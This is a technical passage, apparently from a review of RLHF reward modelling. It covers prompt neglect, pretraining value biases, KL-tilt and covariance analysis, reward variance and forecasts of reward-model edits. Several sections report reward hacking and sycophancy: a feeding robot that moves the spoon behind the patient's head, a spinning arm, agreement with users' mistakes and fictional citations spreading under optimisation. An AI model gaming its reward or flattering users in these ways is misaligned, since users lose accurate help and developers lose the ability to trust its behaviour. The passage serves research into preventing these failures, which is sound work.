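Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested how much an 8-billion-parameter reward model used the prompt. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and measured the gap between the two scores, then replaced each prompt with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. They explain that different training examples usually contain different responses, so widening the gap lowers the loss even if the model ignores the prompt.

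They also built a dataset on which a model should have done worse if it ignored the prompt. Starting from preferences on Reddit, they added copies of some pairs with the labels reversed. Each copied prompt asked for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever suited the response that people had originally rejected. A model that used the prompts could have learned both sets of labels, but the 1-billion-parameter model they trained came to favour the originally rejected responses regardless of the prompt. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, it averaged 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone. Both results are close to guessing, so the change in what the model preferred is better evidence than the benchmark scores.

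Swapping prompts may exaggerate the problem. A response often reveals what the user asked. For example, an itinerary that opens "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states the destination and the budget. Movva and colleagues suggest this is one reason that adding the prompt to their text representations did not improve predictions of people's choices. A swapped prompt also leaves both responses off topic, which should be rare for a policy that answers the question it receives. The weakness matters most when the same responses should be ranked in opposite orders for two prompts, such as when one user wants a single sentence and another wants a full explanation.

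Reward models may also leave other information in the text unused. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict choices in HH-RLHF. With text alone, none reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.84 when they added four numbers for each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how similar it was to the prompt. The text already contained most of this information, so ordinary training had not made full use of it, even though frequent and simple features have an advantage under the loss.

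### Values left over from pretraining

A reward model starts from a language model that already represents some distinctions more strongly than others. Those distinctions can get weight sooner, because the gradient is proportional to the difference in a feature between the two responses in a preference pair. If the responses seldom differ in some respect, training does little to change how the model initially treats it.

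In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preferences, but the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

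Christian and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same preference pairs with the same settings, to separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

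More data reduced the difference, and on a second dataset, tested with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. That figure may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on either Llama or Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Another pair of reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their training method was designed to preserve the original models' ability to generate text.

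These experiments used one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting scores. They also did not establish how the bias passes from the language model to the reward model, so the gradient explanation is plausible but untested. The result still matters because developers may choose a base model for its benchmark accuracy and get a set of values along with it.

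### When a larger reward model is further from the truth

A larger reward model can represent more features, but it may use the extra capacity to fit its training pairs more closely. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot arm to a target or feeding a patient with a spoon. A program labelled pairs of robot movements using each task's known true reward. They trained reward models on those labels, then used the reward models to train robot policies.

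One study compared a small network with layers of 128 and 64 units to a larger one with three layers of 256 units. It used EPIC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent and grows as they diverge.

| Situations used for the comparison | Small network's distance from the true reward | Large network's distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the reward model's training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
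| Those the trained policy reached | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network predicted the true reward slightly better on its training data but clearly worse in the states the policy reached. In the feeding task, with the most data, the policy's performance improved steadily as the reward model grew. In the arm-reaching task, performance rose at first and then fell below what the smallest model achieved. With little data, larger models generally did worse.

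The feeding task shows that a reward model can rank test pairs accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the face from the front, where the distance and its signed version (positive in front, negative behind) predict the labels equally well. The reward model learned the signed version, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient. It ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In the arm-reaching task, the reward model was 96.6% accurate, but the policy trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% with the true reward. The arm had learned to spin, because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the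 training data.

With 52,326 comparisons instead of 780, all from the same source, success rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task but only from 4% to 10% in the arm-reaching task.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite effect in language models, where optimising against larger reward models produced higher gold rewards. One likely reason is that larger language models usually start with better representations from pretraining, while the robot reward models started from random weights. Extra size gave the robot models more ways to fit the training pairs but no extra knowledge of the task. The robot study is therefore weak evidence that a larger language-based reward model will be worse, but it does show that a reward model can fit the labelled pairs better and still make larger errors elsewhere.

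### Should training data contain only strong preferences?

Developers can change what the loss emphasises by choosing which pairs to keep. They can keep pairs with a wide range of preference strengths, from near-ties to obvious choices, or keep only pairs in which one response is clearly better. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for the second approach in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*.

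They trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF comparisons and used its score gap on each pair to measure preference strength. They kept between 40% and 100% of the pairs, starting with the largest gaps, trained new reward models on these subsets, and used PPO to train policies against those models. Random subsets of the same sizes served as controls. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the human-preferred answers in the test set. The table gives the policies' win rates at the best subset size for each method.

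| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score gaps | Share kept by score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering helped all three models. Performance generally improved until about half the data remained, then fell. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model learning too simple a preference from the uniform pairs that remained. The filtered and unfiltered Llama 2 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference between the policies.

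The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. If $p$ is the true chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, training on a single label treats $p$ as 1. The paper derives a squared error for this that shrinks as $p$ becomes higher and more uniform across pairs. But the derivation averages the score gaps separately from $p$, although the score gap determines $p$ in the Bradley–Terry model. Without that separation, the error for one pair is $(1-p)$ times the score gap, which is 0 at an even split, approaches 0 near certainty, and is largest at a $p$ of about 0.78. The theory therefore gives no reason to discard near-ties, and the case for filtering depends on the experiments.

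A better explanation may be that many small-gap pairs have unreliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the human label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest gaps. Removing the smallest-gap pairs removes a lot of label noise.

The filter may also remove the differences that a reward model most needs to learn. A small gap means only that the first reward model gave the two responses similar scores. If that model had learned to reward length but not to penalise factual errors, it would score two equally long answers similarly even if one contained an error, and the filter would discard the pair. Errors that Xing calls hard because they are hidden are at particular risk, since raters tend to miss them too. Lin and colleagues did not check which kinds of difference their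 filter removed, and their evaluator, GPT-4, could overlook some of the same errors.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can also go wrong when raters choose well. People often prefer something because of what it leads to, but a label doesn't show whether they value it as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing the two can ruin a policy.

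The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the middle state −1, and the goal a large reward $M$. An agent can stay where it is or try to move on. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A move from the middle state always reaches the goal, and the agent then returns to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move on, and the worst is to stay in the middle state, which gives −1 per step.

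If $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, always moving earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose a learned reward is correct for the common state and the goal but gives the middle state 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. Staying in the middle state then earns 5 per step under the learned reward, while always moving earns 1.03. A policy trained on this reward stays in the middle state and earns a true reward of −1 per step. The same happens if the learned reward for the middle state is anything above 0.99, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the goal's reward.

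Ordinary preference learning can produce a much larger error than that. Suppose a rater compares two single steps from the same state and chooses the one that leads to the better future. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons covering all states, the standard method recovers each state's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. In the example, the middle state would score 97.1 above the common state, almost as high as the goal's 99.0, because it leads to the goal next.

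Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward reached the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model rewarded a position from which people expected progress. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons between transcripts of good therapy. Early in treatment, therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. An AI rewarded for each short success might repeat that exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming.

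The problem is most severe when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and the step before it is easy to repeat, so it matters more for agents carrying out long tasks than for a chatbot that writes one answer and stops. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the exact confusion in the proofs is unlikely to occur in practice. But intermediate steps often appear in many more comparisons than completed goals do, and they predict people's choices well, so the standard loss encourages a reward model to learn them.

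## Which reward differences change a policy's behaviour

The standard loss determines which differences a reward model learns, but a learned difference matters in RLHF only if it changes what the policy writes. Some large score gaps have no effect on the policy, while a gap of half a point on a feature found in one answer in a hundred can spread that feature to nearly every answer. The effect depends on how often the policy already gives each kind of answer and on the strength of the KL penalty.

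### The best policy under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for a single prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt.

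*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

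Under this formula, if one response scores 1 point above another, training multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only the ratio of the score gap to $\beta$ matters. With no penalty, the policy that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfectly correct, since people usually want some variety.

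Developers cannot sample from this ideal policy directly, because choosing each next word would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning approaches the ideal policy through many small updates and may stop well short of it.

### Differences that have no effect

Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer to one prompt. This multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{5/\beta}$, so the factor cancels, leaving the policy unchanged. The shift also cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss.

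A shift for each prompt cancels exactly in the formula, but not in every training algorithm. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO can make different updates under two reward models that differ only by such shifts. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the prompt's usual reward, and the shift initially makes that estimate wrong by the same amount. RLOO, a simpler algorithm common in recent research, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which removes the shift. Shifts also matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to choose which answers to keep as training data. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that a reward model's accuracy on pairs gives no information about its shifts, whereas fitting a reward model to numerical ratings does constrain them.

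Score differences among responses that the policy never produces have no effect either, because any score multiplied by a probability of 0 is 0. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means too rarely to be sampled in training. A run that draws 512 responses at each of 200 steps draws about 100,000 in total. A response with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear, and the policy could not learn from its score unless related responses became more common first.

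Whether a reward difference matters depends on the policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its average score can never lower the average true reward. They prove that, when all possible policies are considered, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. A developer can therefore call a difference harmless only for the policies that training is likely to reach.

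### The covariance rule

The tilt formula covers whole responses, but developers usually want to know about features, such as how many answers contain a list. Let $f(y)$ be the amount of a feature in response $y$, and suppose a developer changes the reward by $\Delta r$. The new best policy multiplies the old one's probabilities by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ and renormalises, so the feature's new average is

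$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f\, e^{\Delta r/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\Delta r/\beta}\right]}$$

where both averages are over the old policy's responses to one prompt. If $\Delta r$ is small compared with $\beta$, then $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + \Delta r/\beta$. Substituting this and dropping the terms in $1/\beta^2$ gives

$$\text{change in average } f \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,\Delta r] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta r]}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)}{\beta}$$

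The covariance is positive when responses with more of the feature tend to get more reward. It must be computed over answers to the same prompt, because $Z(x)$ normalises each prompt separately. For example, a reward model might give high scores to all answers about cooking, which tend to contain lists. Lists and scores would then be correlated across the dataset, but adding a list to a particular answer would not increase its reward.

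A feature can become more common even if the reward does not score it directly. If longer answers contain more errors and an edit to the reward favours length, errors will increase because they have a positive covariance with the change in reward.

The rule also holds well before the policy nears its optimum. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each response's probability by roughly $e^{\eta r}$ and renormalises, so the same algebra gives a change of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$ per step. Only the multiplier differs, being about $\eta$ times the number of steps early in training and $1/\beta$ at the optimum.

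### Common and rare features

Suppose every answer with a certain feature gets a reward bonus of 0.5. If a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's answers have it, the tilt formula gives the feature's new frequency as $p\,e^{0.5/\beta}/(p\,e^{0.5/\beta} + 1 - p)$.

| Starting frequency | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
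| 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 2.2% |

Which reward difference changes the policy's behaviour more depends on how hard the developer optimises it. At $\beta = 1$, the common feature gains 12 percentage points, about 20 times the rare feature's gain of 0.6. With stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.05$, the common feature gains 50 points and the rare one almost 99.

The covariance rule is accurate only in the first column. The covariance is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, so at $\beta = 1$ the rule predicts 62.5% for the common feature and 1.5% for the rare one, close to the exact values. At $\beta = 0.05$ it predicts 11% for the rare feature and an impossible 300% for the common one.

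Wrongly rewarding a flaw can spread it much further than failing to penalise it. If 1% of answers have a flaw, a mistaken reward can put it in nearly all of them, while a missing penalty leaves it at 1%. A missing penalty becomes serious when the flaw accompanies something that the reward model rewards. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers cite a source, and one in five of those sources does not exist. The reward model gives 0.5 points for any citation and cannot tell real sources from fictional ones. At $\beta = 0.05$, almost every answer will cite a source, and the share citing a fictional one will rise from 2% to 20%. If the reward model also subtracted 0.5 points for a fictional source, that share would fall to roughly 1 in 90,000.

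Whether a source exists is therefore a policy-relevant difference, meaning that the trained policy would behave differently if the reward model captured it. But fewer than 4% of random pairs of the starting policy's answers differ in this way, so learning the difference would lower a reward model's standard loss only slightly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version of the covariance rule that is exact at any strength of optimisation:

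$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(f,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

A feature that is either present or absent becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it, and less common if they have a lower one. Because the exponential gives very high scores extra weight, the direction can reverse as $\beta$ falls and optimisation gets stronger. Suppose half the answers to a question correct the user's mistake and all score 1. The other half agree with the mistake. Nine in ten of those score 0, but one in ten is so warmly written that it scores 3. Agreement scores lower on average, and at $\beta = 2$ it falls from 50% of answers to 45%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the few warm answers raise it to 85%.

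Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n to a different model's responses. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is partly expected, since best-of-n picks whatever the reward model scores highest. But the result is useful because gaps measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change for another.

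Unlike the tilt, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If a feature appears in 1% of responses, and responses with it always score higher than those without it, it will appear in 15% of selected responses at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100, whatever the size of the score gap.

A rare feature spread this way in OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

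During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the personality, where OpenAI had not applied that reward. The tilt formula would predict no change there, because it treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI adds that later training on the model's own outputs can reinforce such a habit. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting what a reward encourages on the prompts where it is applied than for predicting where the behaviour will spread.

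### Forecasting the response to an edited reward model

Developers often edit a reward model to fix an unwanted behaviour in the policy, but they usually find out whether the edit worked only after an expensive training run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the covariance rule could predict an edit's effect before training.

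The policies and reward models came from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which introduced the term "rent" for proxy reward without a corresponding gold reward. The policies were six versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each trained for 600 steps of reinforcement learning. A typical answer contained about 16 headers and bold phrases and about 15 list markers. Of all answers, 39% ended with a summary and 3% with a list of external resources.

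Wang and colleagues deliberately changed how much the reward model rewarded these four features. They took answers, deleted only one feature from each, such as the headers, and added each original and its stripped copy to the training data as a pair. They labelled each pair with the original reward model's prediction, shifted up to increase the reward for the feature or down to reduce it. A placebo reward model was trained on the same pairs with unshifted labels. They trained each of the six starting policies with eight combinations of shifts and with the placebo, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each.

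Before any run, they drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored the responses with all the reward models, and calculated the covariance of each feature with the change in score. They then fixed the forecasts and the analysis plan. For comparison, they also tried a method from economics that measures the average drop in score after deleting each feature, then multiplies the change in these drops by the covariances among the features.

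A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight edits from the main analysis because answers grew so long that many reached the length limit. The other six edits could each change four features, giving 24 possible changes. For 20 of these, the forecast direction was the same for all six starting policies, and it was correct every time by the end of training.

The price method and the covariance rule both got all 20 directions right, so correct directions are not strong evidence for the covariance rule in particular. They differed on the size of the changes. The table shows how much of the variation in the policies' responses each method explained at the end of training.

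| Test | Covariance rule | Price method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted edits, all three main features | 82% | 50% |
| Headers and bold only | 71% | 87% |
| List markers only | 91% | 66% |
| Length only | 84% | 7% |
| Planted edits, with the GRPO algorithm | 75% | 55% |
| Real reward-model upgrades, refitted | 77% | 30% |

GRPO resembles RLOO but also divides each response's advantage over the others by the spread of scores for that prompt.

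Estimating the reward for each feature separately falls short mostly on length. When an edit raised the reward for headers, the long answers that usually contain headers also gained reward, which the separate estimates missed. The effects of individual features also did not sum to their combined effect. Deleting headers and bold lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.485. The covariance rule avoids these problems because it uses the actual score changes on whole responses.

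The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues fitted one multiplier per feature after seeing the results. The forecasts they fixed in advance gave only the relative sizes of the changes. In a stricter test, they reused those multipliers unchanged, started from three of the policies, and replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. The covariance rule explained 66% of the response and got all seven consistent directions right. It did worse on headers after an upgrade to a reward model built on Llama, when the policy added 3.5 times as many as forecast, though the forecast increase was small.

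The fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49. The runs used $\beta = 0.005$, for which the tilt formula gives $1/\beta = 200$, so the policies had moved only about a quarter as far as the formula predicts. To find out why, Wang and colleagues increased the reward for headers and lists in further experiments and varied $\beta$. At first, formatting increased at about the same speed at every $\beta$, as the covariance rule predicts for early training. It then levelled off at 3.9 extra elements per answer for $\beta = 0.01$, 6.0 for 0.005 and 7.4 for 0.0025, whereas the formula predicts that the increase doubles each time $\beta$ halves.

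This may be because small updates and clipping act like an extra KL penalty, but that explanation fitted increases in the KL coefficient better than decreases. In any case, developers should not treat the tilt formula's end point as a forecast of a real run.

All these results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and features that a program can detect and delete. It is unclear how well the rule would predict a feature like truthfulness, though a developer could apply the same calculation to any feature they can measure.

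### Why the forecasts of rent reversed

Rent is also a property of a response, so it can replace $f$ in the covariance rule. An edit should raise rent if it gives more reward to answers whose proxy reward already exceeds their gold reward. Wang and colleagues forecast each planted edit's effect on rent. Over steps 20–30, the forecast and actual rankings of the six edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. By steps 160–200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77.

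The table shows whether each edit raised or lowered the reward for three features. Changes in rent are in standard deviations compared with the placebo, and the last column shows how much further the policy had moved from its starting point.

| Headers | Lists | Summaries | Forecast covariance | Rent, steps 20–30 | Rent, steps 160–200 | Extra KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Lowered | Raised | 0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.001 |
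| Raised | Lowered | Lowered | 0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 | 0.008 |
| Raised | Raised | Raised | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 | 0.006 |
| Raised | Raised | Lowered | 0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 | 0.045 |
| Lowered | Lowered | Lowered | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 | 0.069 |
| Lowered | Raised | Lowered | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 | 0.091 |

The edit in the last row looked best in the forecast and early in training, but it ended up the worst. A short pilot run would also have misled a developer, because the ranking observed at step 25 had reversed by step 200.

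Wang and colleagues attribute the failed rent forecasts to covariances taken from the starting policy's responses, which become out of date as the policy changes. Edits that moved the policy further tended to end with more rent (Spearman 0.89). Two of the edits that moved it furthest lowered the reward for headers, and in those runs headers fell about as much as forecast early on but more than twice as much as forecast by the end. Nearly all the late increase in rent came from falling gold reward, which the features the researchers tracked did not account for, so the forecasts of formatting and length could stay accurate while the forecasts of rent failed.

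Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so they tested it with new runs that raised or lowered the reward penalty on formatting by equal amounts. In all nine comparisons, the policy again moved further when the penalty was lowered than when it was raised. But gold reward did not consistently fall more when the policy moved further, so how far the policy moved does not by itself explain the loss of quality.

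They also recalculated the covariances from the policies at step 400. With the reward model edited to reward formatting less, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at $\beta = 0.02$. At $\beta = 0.005$ it had reversed, so the edited reward model now favoured formatting more than the placebo did. They do not know why it reversed, but these results show that an incentive measured at the start of training can become stronger or change direction later.

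Differences in the spread of the edited models' scores do not explain the reversal, because it happened again after the researchers equalised the spread, and again with GRPO. The three real upgrades did not reverse. Rent fell and gold reward rose under each, in the order forecast, at both the start and the end of training. None of them lowered the price of headers. Formatting and length increased under every upgrade even as rent fell, so longer and more heavily formatted answers are not by themselves proof of over-optimisation.

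Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariances at a checkpoint during training. This requires one more round of sampling and scoring, which is far less work than another training run.

### Reward variance

The covariance rule also shows how quickly training improves the reward. With the reward itself as the feature, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward among the policy's responses to a prompt:

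$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

The variance of the reward under a policy is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from that policy. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, training will change the policy very little, even if the reward model ranks those responses correctly.

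Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance limits how fast a policy can learn. For a language model that chooses each token from a probability distribution, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $1/v^{1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to both gold and proxy reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

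*MMR1* (2025) complements this result by proving that, for a basic policy-gradient method with no KL penalty, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. In both papers, low variance is a warning sign that training on a prompt may achieve little, but high variance guarantees improvement only in the reward used for training.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly even if its scores have almost no variance. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 is as accurate as one that scores them 3, 0 and −3. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model, and quickly when trained with one that misranks nearly every pair. Their inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher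 than all others, so the policy soon learns to give that answer. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

They also tested the idea on language models, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy and a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of on-policy pairs (pairs of the policy's own responses) and pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. The table gives the results for three of the five proxies, the low-variance model and the gold reward.

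| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model improved in gold reward much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. Over roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall.

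Across the six reward models other than the gold one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after half a pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because one of the six was a perfectly accurate model that the researchers had deliberately made hard to learn from. With a smaller Pythia policy, the correlation was 0.41 for variance alone and 0.89 for the average.

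The covariance rule explains why the combination works better. At first, gold reward rises in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Accuracy is a rough guide to the correlation, and reward variance determines the proxy's standard deviation. If either the correlation or the proxy's standard deviation is close to 0, gold reward hardly rises.

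The tilt formula shows why the policy learned so little from the low-variance model. Dividing rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $\beta$ by 1,000. The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so on half the prompts the policy trained as if $\beta$ were about 50 and had almost no incentive to change.

Razin and colleagues put the models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. On this scale, the gold reward's within-prompt variance is 0.256, so about three-quarters of the spread in its scores was between prompts, where it has no effect on the policy. *Poolwise* shows that the Bradley–Terry loss does not control the between-prompt part, so two reward models with identical loss and accuracy can have very different within-prompt variance after scaling. Razin and colleagues found similar trends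 when they scaled the scores by their spread within prompts instead, so the choice of scale cannot fully explain them.

Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance, but it is not a reliable fix because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the trends. They suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between responses, but did not test this. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

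### Why the best reward model differs between policies

Reward variance depends on which responses a policy is likely to give, so a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes gives the first model's high-scoring answer but almost never the second's will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second answer but almost never the first, and the two policies can start with the same average gold reward.

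The same pattern appeared with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Different policies gained the most gold reward from different reward models. High variance was not enough on its own. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4 out of 100, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because it often preferred the wrong answers.

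A reward model's suitability therefore depends partly on which features make its scores vary. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but its answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies, and Nvidia found that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

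## How reward-model errors grow under optimisation

Even if a reward model's errors average 0 over all of a policy's responses, the responses that training favours will have inflated scores, because a response can score highly either by being excellent or by being fairly good and overrated. The harder a developer selects for high scores, the more inflated the selected responses' scores will be.

Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both parts are normally distributed around 0. Among responses with proxy score $\hat r$, the average gold reward is then

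$$\hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, and on average 80% of any proxy score is gold reward. A random response has an average error of 0. The top scorer among 16 responses has an average proxy score of 1.97 and an average gold reward of 1.58. Among 1,000 responses, these averages are 3.62 and 2.90. The average overestimate for the top scorer therefore grows from 0.39 to 0.72 with no change in the reward model.

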